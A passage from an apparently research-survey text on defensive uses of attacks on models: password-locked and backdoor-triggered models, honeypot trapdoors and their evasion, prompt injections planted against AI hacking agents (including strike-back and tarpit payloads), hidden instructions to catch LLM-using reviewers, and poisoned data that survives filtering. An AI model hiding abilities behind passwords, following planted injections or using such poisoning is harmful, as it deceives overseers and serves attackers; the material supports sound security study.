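A developer can also give the trigger to some users and withhold it from others. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They wanted to test whether auditors could uncover abilities that a model does not normally show. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses similar training for access control, giving qualified users a key to knowledge that the model withholds from everyone else.

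Later fine-tuning often opens such locks. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good worked examples can bring back the hidden ability without the password.

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock for an organisation that fine-tunes a model through another company's service and fears that someone will steal its login key. The organisation adds a wake phrase, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", to the start of 90% of its training questions and keeps their correct answers. It leaves the other 10% of questions unchanged but replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." The phrase acts as a backdoor trigger, but the model needs it to behave well, whereas an ordinary trigger causes bad behaviour. The training data never pairs a question that lacks the phrase with its correct answer, because that would teach the model to work without the phrase.

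With the wake phrase, six open models answered nearly every question. Without it, most of them answered close to none, although the rate reached 14% for one model on one set of questions. The lock was less consistent on GPT-4o mini, which Su and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Without the phrase, the model answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19.45% of questions in medical conversations. Unlocked models were usually about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned ones, but the accuracy of one Mistral model fell from 51% to 36% on a set of English questions.

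Su and colleagues also tried wrong wake words on two locks, one set to a dictionary word and the other to an invented name:

| Tried on a lock set to "Vivid" | Questions answered | Tried on a lock set to "SylphicMind" | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrant | 100% | EtherealMind | 99.8% |
| Bright | 99.8% | AiryIntellect | 0.2% |
| Lively | 99.8% | SpiritConsciousness | 0.2% |
| Spark | 33.1% | Spark | 0% |
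| Echo | 17.3% | Echo | 0% |
| Random characters | 3.5% | Random characters | 0% |

An ordinary password check accepts only the exact password, but a network generalises from its training examples. Here the training data contained no wrong wake words, so nothing in training required the model to reject "Vibrant" while accepting "Vivid". An invented name is clearly better, but one of its three near-variants still unlocked the model almost completely. Su and colleagues point out that someone working through a dictionary would cause many refusals, which the operator could notice, though this helps less if one of the first few guesses is right.

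*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) examined four password schemes as a way for chatbot companies to sell features such as mathematics or coding separately. All four locked a feature and restored it with the correct password. But they also reduced the quality of features that should have stayed open, and none had shown that it could lock several features at once. Adversarial prompts, which an attacker computes on a different model with the same kind of lock, got past three of the schemes. A paying customer could also give the password to friends, and better training would not prevent that.

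He and colleagues therefore do without a secret password. Their system identifies the customer through the company's ordinary accounts, then attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each feature the customer hasn't bought. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for one feature. To train it, they use an attack technique to find the change in the model's internal activations that would most easily produce the forbidden answer, then train the adapter to refuse despite that change.

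Simply adding several adapters together made the model answer "Sorry, sorry" to everything. He et al. solved this by limiting the combined adapter's strength in each layer to that of the strongest single adapter. In their tests, the model refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and adversarial prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time. The open features lost at most 7% of their performance.

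*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) also uses a key. It adds secret mathematical transforms to the model's internal activations so that queries with the correct key get a meaningful answer and all others get a dummy response.

### Trapdoors for attackers

The trigger can also be bait. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), from the Chicago laboratory that later made Glaze, planted weak spots in image classifiers for attackers to find. They call these trapdoors and compare them to honeypots, decoys that network administrators set up to lure intruders.

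An attacker searches for an adversarial perturbation by lowering the loss for the wrong label. A trapdoor creates an easy way to lower that loss, and the search tends to follow it. The attack changes the label, but it also produces a pattern inside the network that the owner can recognise.

To build one for a label y′, the owner chooses a faint pattern Δ. In the full version, this consists of five small squares of random noise, blended into the picture at a tenth of full strength. The owner adds the pattern to some training pictures, gives them the label y′, and trains the classifier f to minimise

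L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x + Δ), y′)

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures, the second plants the trapdoor, and λ sets the balance between them.

The owner then records a signature, S = E[g(x + Δ)], where g(x) is the list of activations just before the network's output and E is the average over many pictures. For each new picture, the system computes the cosine similarity between the picture's activations and the signature, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system treats the picture as an attack. The owner sets the threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept.

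Shan and colleagues tested six attack methods on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. With a trapdoor for every label and false alarms on 5% of ordinary pictures, the system detected at least 94% of attacks in every case. The face classifier had 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. A 5% false alarm rate would still be a nuisance in a busy service. With false alarms at 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%.

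Removing the trapdoors didn't help an attacker much. Shan and colleagues computed perturbations on cleaned copies of the classifiers, but no more than 6.7% of those perturbations worked on the originals. Poor transfer is a problem for people who protect photos, but here it helps the classifier's owner. The accompanying proof is more limited than the experiments. It shows that a picture whose activations resemble a trapdoor's will fool the classifier, but not that every successful attack must resemble one.

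Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, looked for attacks that the honeypot defense would miss. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that took him two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final result. The attack alternates between two aims. While the classifier still labels the picture correctly, each step pushes the picture towards a wrong label, leaving out any part of the step that would make it easier to detect. Once the label is wrong, each step makes the picture less similar to the signature that the defense uses to detect attacks.

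At a 10% false alarm rate, the detector caught none of these attacks. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean picture, fell to 0.02, far below the 0.5 that guessing would give.

This attack uses the signature, which the owner could try to keep secret. But Carlini showed that an attacker can estimate it by running an ordinary attack A on many pictures and averaging the resulting activations:

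S̃ = E[g(A(x))]

The trapdoor draws ordinary attacks towards the signature, so the average of those attacks is close to the signature, and attackers can learn from it what to avoid. Bait has this weakness because it works only if attackers find it, whereas a secret password can work without outsiders learning anything about it.

The conference had already accepted the paper when Carlini offered to test the defence. Shan and colleagues added the results to the published version and acknowledged that the attacks broke the basic design. In their own tests on handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time. When they compared only a random 5% of the neurons, a selection the owner can change at any time, the success rate fell to about 40%. They concluded that "clearly much more work is needed". Carlini called the break partial because it covered only the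 basic design, and he did not test the amended one.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later refined Carlini's method in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* and applied it to a version of the defense with random neuron selection. At a 5% false alarm rate, 100% of attacks on the everyday-object classifier succeeded, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. Shan's team confirmed that the pictures evaded detection. Bryniarski and colleagues assumed full access to the detector, which Shan's team had expected owners to keep private and replace after a leak. An attacker who can only send pictures to a service would find this harder. But the original claim covered attackers with a copy of the classifier, and the evidence no longer supports that claim.

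### A signature check beside the network

Locks such as Su and colleagues' are imprecise because a network has to learn the trigger from examples. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) replaces the learned trigger with a digital signature, which is different from the activation signature of a trapdoor. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for any message, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. Forging a code without the private key is infeasible.

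The design, based on 2022 theoretical work by Goldwasser and others, places a small verification program beside the network. In the harmful version, an attacker hides a signed message in the least significant bits of a picture's pixels. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the network's output. On CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy from 92.29% to 0.80%. The backdoor did not activate if even one pixel was in the wrong place.

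For user authentication, Ngo and colleagues reverse the arrangement:

M(x) = f(x) if the signature is valid, and a scrambled answer otherwise

The user supplies a private key along with a batch of pictures. The system turns part of the first picture into a message, signs it with that key and checks the signature. If the check fails, the system changes the classifier's answers. With a valid key, the classifier scored 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. Without one, it scored 9.91% and 0.09%, about as well as guessing.

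A nearly correct key fails completely, so this lock has no equivalent of "Vibrant". Retraining the classifier doesn't weaken the check either, because the check is not in the classifier's weights. For the same reason, a thief with the files could delete the check and keep a working classifier. Ngo and colleagues therefore limit their claims to black-box access, where users can only send inputs and receive outputs.

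Black-box access is still enough to copy what the model does. A customer with a valid key can send in thousands of pictures, save each picture x with the answer f(x), and train a new classifier on the pairs. The answers come from the network alone, so the new classifier learns the network's task without the check. Cryptography prevents people from forging a signature, but this customer doesn't need to forge one, because the service is supposed to give them correct answers.

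Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a watermark that uses the same verification program, and suggest limiting queries or adding user authentication. Authentication keeps strangers from collecting answers and gives the company an account to investigate, but it doesn't stop a paying customer or someone with a stolen key. Query limits slow them down, but also hinder honest customers who need many queries.

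### What a trained lock depends on

Someone without permission can get past a lock in a model's weights by finding a trigger that works, retraining the model until the trigger no longer matters, or sending the model input that bypasses the developer's prompt. The lock therefore works only if the trigger stays secret, outsiders can't access the weights, and the owner controls the prompt.

Secrecy has to cover more than the exact trigger. In tests on language models with harmful backdoors, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also worked and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Investigators can also get close to a trigger by studying the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of a model whose trigger was a fixed string containing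 the word "DEPLOYMENT" ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but getting that close would have been enough for the lock set to "Vivid". Random tokens are safer triggers because they have no synonyms.

Keeping a model's weights private is not enough to protect a password lock if customers can still influence training. He and colleagues note that outsiders can't use fine-tuning to unlock a feature when they only have access to the model's answers. That is true of a plain chatbot, but if a company also sells fine-tuning of the locked model, customers can change the weights without seeing them. Wang and colleagues kept a safety behaviour in place under these conditions by adding their own examples to each customer's training run. They did not test whether the same approach would preserve a password lock.

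Li and colleagues put all their triggers in the system prompt, where the owner can set them and users can't see them. The switches mostly survived further training on ordinary instructions, but training on computer code weakened some of them. They expect the method to hold up best when the owner controls the system prompt and later training data doesn't introduce competing instructions. Adding more switches also carries a risk. Two of the models handled all four at once with little loss, but in Gemma 2 the access switch became much less reliable when combined with the others.

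When later training weakens a switch, the consequences depend on what the trigger does. If it unlocks a feature, customers lose something they bought and will probably complain. If it activates refusals, the model starts answering dangerous questions, and the company may not find out for some time. Li and colleagues found that, in some models, the safety switches were more sensitive to later training than the others. A company that relies on a secret prefix for safety would therefore need to retest the model with and without the prefix after every update.

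## The case for attacking automated visitors

An AI agent breaks into a server by repeatedly running a command, reading the server's reply and deciding what to try next. The server's owner cannot train a trigger into the agent's model, but writes much of what the model reads during the attack. The owner can therefore put a prompt injection in a reply, and can wait to do so until a visitor has done something incriminating.

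Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe this kind of defence as a change to the agent's surroundings. An agent A with an aim o observes the state e of the system it is attacking and chooses an action a. The defence M alters what it observes:

a = A(o, e) becomes a = A(o, M(e))

The defender doesn't need access to A or need to know o. But M can change only the parts of e that the defender controls, so the defense works only if the agent looks at one of those parts before it finds a real way in.

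### Mantis

Mantis, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, runs fake services called decoys beside a server's real ones. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a web login page with a textbook flaw in how it queries its database. Both weaknesses are common in published hacking exercises, so they appear often in language models' training data, and the models tend to try them early.

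A decoy behaves like an ordinary insecure service until a visitor exploits it, and then Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's next reply. Pasquini and colleagues say they wait because exploiting a flaw is evidence of hostile intent and because an agent that has just made progress is easier to steer. Presenting the instruction as the next step of the attack worked better than ordering the agent to ignore earlier instructions.

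People don't normally see the instruction. In a terminal, control codes make it invisible, and on a web page it sits in a comment that browsers don't display. The model receives the raw text, including the instruction. A human intruder therefore gets no warning that the service is a decoy, and an honest person who connects by accident isn't harmed.

The second decoy is better than the first at separating hostile visitors from legitimate ones. Nobody types a database attack into a login form by accident, but anonymous login is a long-established way of offering files to the public, so a legitimate program that catalogues file servers might set off the first decoy.

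One of Mantis's two possible aims is to trap the agent in a tarpit, a fake file system that creates new folders whenever the agent opens one. The folder names suggest backups and passwords, and each listing repeats the instruction to keep looking. In the experiments, the agents kept going deeper and never turned back. Listings with thousands of folders also raise the attacker's costs, because companies charge for language models by the amount of text processed.

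The other aim is to strike back by using the hidden instruction to get the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the agent's machine. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that this raises legal and ethical problems and achieves little if the attacker has isolated the machine.

Mantis was tested against three openly available hacking agents running on GPT-4o, two of which also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines, each containing a secret string to retrieve. Without Mantis, they retrieved it in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they retrieved it in less than 3%. About 95.4% of runs counted as successes for Mantis, meaning that the agent failed and also either opened its machine to the defender or stayed in the tarpit until the run reached its limit.

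The practice machines were very easy to break into, which made the test harder for Mantis. An agent typically needed only five or six actions to exploit the real flaw. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent made mistakes attacking the fake login page, gave up and moved on to a real service. The result is strong for 2024 models in agents that had no warning about decoys.

### False leads instead of orders

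A model is most likely to recognise this approach as a trick when it includes an explicit order. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques against intruding agents, only one of which requires prompt injection. Most of the others plant false information where the agent will look, such as a log entry that lists the system as having no known flaws, or a circle of files that each refer to the next. GPT-4o noticed such a circle but followed it again to double-check. Another technique plants a question that the model is trained, for safety, not to answer, in the hope that it will refuse to continue the attack.

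When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added typical injection wording to their planted texts, most became less effective, often because the model or the company's service detected the manipulation.

The defender plants this material before the attack, so the agent acts last, as a scraper does. But a scraper can study one photo indefinitely, while an agent in an unfamiliar network has to act on what it reads, though any of it may be false. A wrong guess wastes time or raises an alarm.

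Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted 249 texts in 17 kinds of places, including file names, web pages and configuration files, and tested them on agents running on four models. On average, the texts worked between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. False information counted as working if the agent copied it into its notes, which might not stop an attack.

They also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted texts and three times without. The agent, which used GPT-4o, never got into a defended machine, but on four of the machines it also failed to exploit a way in when there was no defence. The other seven are better evidence for the defence, because attacks on them had sometimes worked without it.

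An attacker who knows about the technique can try to filter out the false leads. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the GPT-4o agent several kinds of help and measured how many traps still worked and how much honest information the agent wrongly rejected:

| Attacker's precaution | Traps that still worked | Honest information rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | – |
| Excerpts from the paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
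| Majority vote of several detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |
| Model fine-tuned to spot traps | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Separately trained classifier | 5.0% | 66.1% |
| Instructions describing the traps | 1.0% | 94.1% |

The precautions that removed most of the traps also made the agent ignore much of the information it needed for the attack. The trade-off was better for the attacker on Llama 3.1, where instructions describing the traps left 21% of them working and made the agent ignore 29% of the honest information.

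Even a weak trap can be worth planting many times. If each one works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.142, the figure for the majority vote, ten traps give a 78% chance that at least one works. This assumes the traps are independent, which is optimistic because an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise others like it.

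Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put their texts in comments, unused settings and other places that staff rarely read. This makes the texts unlikely to mislead people, but the owner may also run an AI agent to look for flaws, and a false entry saying that there are none would mislead it too. The paper's special passwords are more selective because they contain characters that a person and a language model copy differently. The version entered later shows whether a person or a model read the file, but not whether the reader meant harm.

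### Agents that expect decoys

Attackers can also teach an agent what decoys look like. *Rouxii* (September 2026) compared agents that used the same models and workflow but different prompts. It reports that agents given advice about deception recognised decoy systems 97% of the time, compared with 19% for agents without it. The decoys were widely deployed ones, which are the easiest to describe in a prompt, so an owner who builds an unusual decoy may do better.

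*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The security company Horizon3.ai compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. Its own summary of the study, the white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people.

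*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* also proposes a defence that makes full use of acting last. A language model plans decoys from an application's source code. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so even a working exploit reaches nothing of value. The danger is that the system could mistake an honest customer for an attacker and leave them working in a copy that the business doesn't use.

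Mantis's lead author has moved on to a method that needs no injection. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note that agents are getting better at rejecting injected instructions. Their decoys instead offer the agent something useful in exchange for information about itself. For example, a fake server offers access keys, but the agent must first name its model and write a short record explaining the change it is making. Models write such records differently, so the defender compares the text with samples from known models.

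To be useful, a request must get different responses from different agents. Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminating power of a request g as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(A′))]

Here A and A′ are two different agents, g(A) is the distribution of A's responses, and E is the average over pairs of agents. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two agents have the same distribution of responses and 1 if their responses never overlap. A visitor reveals a lot by filling in a form with free text but almost nothing by opening a home page.

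The decoys also identify the harness, the program that runs the model's commands and passes back the results. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked password reveals which harness it uses. A decoy can also delay a reply and measure how long the harness waits.

On two decoys, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases, where guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. It identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped identify them. The text classifier always picks the closest match among the models it was trained on, so it would misidentify a new one.

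These decoys separate hostile visitors from honest ones by checking whether they request the server's access keys, since an honest visitor has little reason to ask an unknown server for them. This identifies the attacker's software but not the person using it.

### Decoys compared with repairs

Most tests compare a server with decoys to the same server without them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) added a third case, in which the owner fixes the flaw. The target was a mock service holding invented records, with a debugging page that leaked the real access key. In one version, Ghifiardi removed the page. In another, the page stayed but gave out a fake key, and anyone who used that key lost access for 15 minutes.

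A small open model attacked each version 20 times. It stole the records in all 20 attacks on the original service and in none of the attacks on the other two. The fake key therefore prevented no thefts beyond those the repair already prevented, but it exposed the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions, which the repair alone could not do.

This doesn't contradict the Mantis results, because Mantis is for owners who don't know where their flaws are, while the owner in Ghifiardi's experiment knew about the flaw and could fix it. With only 20 attacks and one small model, the data are also consistent with a success rate of up to 16% against either protected version.

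The decoy's position also mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the leaking page instead of replacing it. A different model ignored them all, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. That was one run in each of two set-ups, but it shows why a decoy may do nothing if an attacker can bypass it.

Defenders who use decoys assume that legitimate users never touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the fake key and did not use it. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding in ways that the owner can reverse. The response can also be limited to the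 attacker. In a separate test, a decoy's alert blocked the attacker within about a third of a second, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

### Pages that tell agents to stop

Some agents do harm without breaking into anything, for example by collecting personal details from a public site. A site's owner might stop them by adding text to the page. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) call such text an external kill switch. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, they tested four kinds on web agents given harmful tasks.

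One of the four texts was a direct instruction to stop, and another was a legal notice citing computer misuse laws. The third was a string of characters optimised on a small model to cause refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to classify its task as illegitimate.

Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the page, and the text deserves no credit for that. If I is the share of runs that end this way and K the share in which the agent stops as soon as it meets the text, the text's own success rate is

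K / (1 − I)

By this measure, AutoGuard averaged 47.1% and the direct instruction 46.3%, compared with 22.6% for the legal notice and 3.7% for the optimised characters. The best single result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard on an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could see images. The legal notice stopped 73.5% of ordinary agents running on GPT-5.2 but only 0.16% of agents whose model had lost its safety training. The notice seems to work by invoking rules the model has already been trained to follow.

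Every agent in the tests saw the text, so the rates are upper limits for real websites, where an agent might never open the page or might drop the text. An attacker can also tell the agent in advance to ignore any signal to stop. With that instruction, AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4%.

Lee and colleagues then gave the same pages to agents with harmless tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. The middle column is K, without the correction for earlier refusals.

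| Text on the page | Harmful runs stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct instruction | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The direct instruction stopped nearly all honest agents and only about half of the harmful runs. AutoGuard did better because it has the model judge its task, but honest users still lost most of their agents' work. Mantis avoids much of this problem by waiting for an exploit, whereas text on an ordinary page reaches every agent that reads it. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting such text to pages where misuse does the most damage, such as account settings or bulk downloads. In the longer term, they would prefer a shared protocol through which sites could give agents binding rules.

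Many sites already carry instructions to AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 hidden or visible injections. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 to identify AI bots. The most common wording told the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class that as offensive, but most of the injections came from the sites' own operators, so some of the random-number instructions were probably meant to keep scrapers away.

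Few of these instructions seem to work. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing them. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its markup, which shows where a piece of text comes from, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The instructions also apply equally to scrapers and to programs that summarise the page for blind readers.

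### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

About 2,500 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found instruct any AI to do something recognisable, such as including a particular word in its answer. If that word appears in a sign-up form or forum post, it reveals an automated visitor.

Conference organisers can apply the same test to peer reviewers. If they forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to a language model, they can draw a phrase at random from a list of N and hide an instruction in the manuscript file, perhaps in white text, to use that phrase in the review. A reviewer who reads the paper sees nothing unusual, but one who gives the file to a model may submit a review containing the phrase.

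The calculation for canaries applies here too. If a review written without the instruction contains at most k of the N phrases, the chance that it contains the one the organisers drew is at most k/N. A conference receives many reviews, however, and one false accusation is serious. For m honest reviews,

Pr(at least one false accusation) ≤ m · k / N

With 10,000 honest reviews, a list of 1,000 phrases and k = 1, the organisers could expect up to ten false accusations. If they instead draw two phrases from separate lists of 1,000 and require both to appear, the chance of even one false accusation is at most 1%.

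The calculation accounts only for coincidence. A reviewer using a screen reader, which reads files aloud, may hear the hidden instruction and take it for a request from the organisers. Someone who wrote the whole review but gave the file to a model just to check a few terms might also fail the test, so the rules must specify which uses of models are forbidden.

The test will miss many offenders. A model may ignore the instruction, and a reviewer who knows about the method can look for hidden text or delete the phrase. The organisers should add the instruction themselves, because authors could use the same technique to ask for a favourable review.

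### Injections that protect an agent's user

The developer of an honest agent has the opposite problem, since any page or email the agent reads may contain an injection. Some defences work like injections themselves. In one, called a reminder, the developer's program surrounds the untrusted material with text that restates the user's request and tells the model to ignore other instructions. The reminder restores the user's task with the same kind of wording an attacker uses to try to replace it. The program can add this text without first determining whether the material is hostile.

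Known-answer detection uses the model's weakness as a test. The program picks a secret word s and tells a model to repeat it and to ignore the text x that follows. It then checks the reply:

x is suspect if s is missing from f("repeat s" + x)

If x contains an effective injection, the model follows the injection instead and the word doesn't appear. The test therefore detects injections by their effect on the model, whatever their wording. Developers can set a similar trap by giving the agent a fake tool that no legitimate task requires. If the agent calls it, someone else has probably taken control of the agent.

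Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested some of these defences by giving them to the attacking agent. With GPT-4o, planted texts that used injection wording worked 70.5% of the time without a defence, 55.7% with reminders, and 60.6% when delimiters marked off the untrusted text. For planted texts without injection wording, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 71.6% with reminders. Those texts contain no instructions for a reminder to cancel, and a false log entry can mislead an agent that is still doing its original task.

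Known-answer detection did not reliably separate clean texts from those with injections. The model refused to respond in 24.5% of cases, probably because the material triggered its safety training. Files from a hacking exercise are especially likely to trigger it, so the test might raise fewer false alarms for an agent that handles ordinary email.

### Adversarial CAPTCHAs

A website can also use adversarial CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors before they enter. The site can make a new puzzle for every visit and change its method when solvers learn to beat it. A solver's operator can respond by collecting the new puzzles and training the solver on them. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that any of these designs had been in sustained operation, so it is unclear whether a site could keep solvers out for long.

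A CAPTCHA separates visitors by how they see, which is a poor guide to their intentions. It blocks an AI assistant booking a train ticket for its user and lets through a person paid by a spammer to solve puzzles.

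## Can the target remove the attack or outgrow it?

Nearly every protective use of an attack depends on a weakness in somebody else's model. Sceptics expect the protection to fail, either because the target will remove the particular perturbation, poison or injection, or because the next generation of models will no longer have the weakness. Protectors are betting that it will work for long enough to be worth using. One theorem is relevant for classifiers. For everything else the evidence comes from experiments, and it varies considerably between attacks.

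### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) treat classification as a contest between two parties with limited computation. They prove that every classification task a computer can learn allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence and a transferable attack.

To make a watermark, Alice trains an accurate classifier, gives it to Bob, and later sends him inputs that look like ordinary data. Bob misclassifies many of them, and he doesn't have enough computation to avoid the mistakes or tell that Alice is testing him. Someone with enough computation to train a classifier from scratch could classify the inputs correctly, so the mistakes show that Bob's model came from Alice. The trigger set that Adi and colleagues used isn't a watermark in this sense, because it consists of abstract pictures, which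 a thief could tell apart from ordinary data.

In an adversarial defence, Bob trains an accurate classifier and shows it to Alice, who looks for inputs it gets wrong. Whatever she sends, either the classifier makes few mistakes or Bob notices the attack. He also raises no alarm over ordinary data.

In a transferable attack, Alice never sees Bob's classifier. She produces inputs that look like ordinary data but that any classifier he builds within his computational budget will often get wrong. People who protect photos need something like this, a single δ that works for all F, although here F's computation is limited.

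The proof treats watermarking as a game. Alice chooses how to make a classifier and its test questions, and Bob chooses how to answer them, which may include saying that he suspects a test. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each side has a best mixture of methods that it could reveal in advance without doing worse.

If Bob does well when both players play their best, he can turn his method for getting round watermarks into a defence. He trains his own classifier and answers incoming questions twice, once with the classifier and once with the method. If the two sets of answers differ on many questions, or the method detects a possible test, he flags the questions as suspicious.

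Suppose instead that Alice does well. Her questions then defeat anyone with Bob's budget, even someone who has her classifier. If someone with a larger budget could answer them without her classifier, the mistakes identify her model, so she has a watermark. Otherwise, she has a transferable attack.

The budgets matter. If S is the computation needed to learn the task, then, ignoring logarithms and constants, the options are:

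Watermark: Alice has S, Bob has less than √S

Defence: Alice has less than √S, Bob has S

Transferable attack: Alice has S, Bob has S

Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from the line for the defence. A defender with resources of about T² has enough to build a defence against an attacker with resources of T, if the task allows one. They take the failure of a defence on that scale as evidence that the task allows a transferable attack.

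If T is an hour's work on a modern graphics card, which is more than 10¹⁷ operations, then T² is more than all the world's computers could do in a year. But T² is enough even in the worst case, and a particular defence may need far less, so the rule is a poor guide to how much computation a company would have to do.

Głuch and colleagues also show that all three options occur. If the possible rules behind a task are simple enough (bounded VC-dimension), Bob has a defence even against an attacker with unlimited computation. Some of these simple tasks also allow a watermark that holds against a much weaker Bob, so a task can have more than one of the three.

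Their example of a transferable attack needs cryptography. The task is to decide which side of a line a point is on, and half the points arrive encrypted. Alice learns roughly where the line is and sends encrypted points close to it, where mistakes are most likely. Bob can't distinguish them from other encrypted points, and he needs about the square of her computation to locate the line accurately enough to avoid those mistakes. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack must be hard in a similar way, because it yields two kinds of data that differ greatly but that no computer within the computation limit can tell apart.

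For a protector, the theorem has large gaps. It covers classifiers, not image generators or chatbots. It deals with inputs given to a model after training, so it doesn't apply to Glaze, Nightshade or unlearnable examples, which change the training data. Its formal version guarantees one of the options only for some input sizes. It doesn't cover the encrypted example either, because an encrypted point has many correct answers. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't establish which option a given task allows, and a protector would want to know that for photographs of faces.

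### A poison that survived filtering

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), first published in February, describes a poison that mostly could not be cleaned from the data, even by someone who knew the method. Critics of published protections usually assume that a company with that knowledge can clean its data.

The poison hides a preference in text that looks harmless. Draganov and colleagues privately instruct a language model, the teacher, to love the United Kingdom, for example, and ask it to keep its answers short. The teacher then answers the 52,000 everyday prompts in Alpaca, a public training set. The researchers delete every answer that refers to Britain, using about 100 search patterns and a second model that checks for any trace of favour. The remaining answers just look brief, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Yet when another model, the student, trains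 on them, it starts naming the United Kingdom as its favourite country. The student needn't be related to the teacher, since text from Google's Gemma 3 also changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that work on the data before training, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the answers. In the strongest versions, the defender knew the attack method and the hidden preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the poisoner's choice when asked for its favourite. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

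| Hidden preference | A random tenth deleted | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The filters caught every sample of an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word, but neither the word counts nor the judging models flagged more than 6% of this poison. Paraphrasing removed three-quarters of the effect for Stalin, and on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates them. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped one of the four preferences completely. So the poison survived every defence in most cases, though often in a weaker form.

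Testing the trained model worked better than testing the data, at least for the simple version of the attack. Direct questions led a judging model to report a problem in 100% of trials, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

An ordinary owner would struggle to use any of this. The main experiments poisoned all of the training data. When only part of it was poisoned, the effect depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of samples, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A novelist's books are a tiny share of a large model's training data. The poisoned text also has to come from a model with a hidden instruction, so the novelist would have to let a machine rewrite the books. The attack also only makes the trained model favor Reagan or the United Kingdom,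 which does the trainer little harm.

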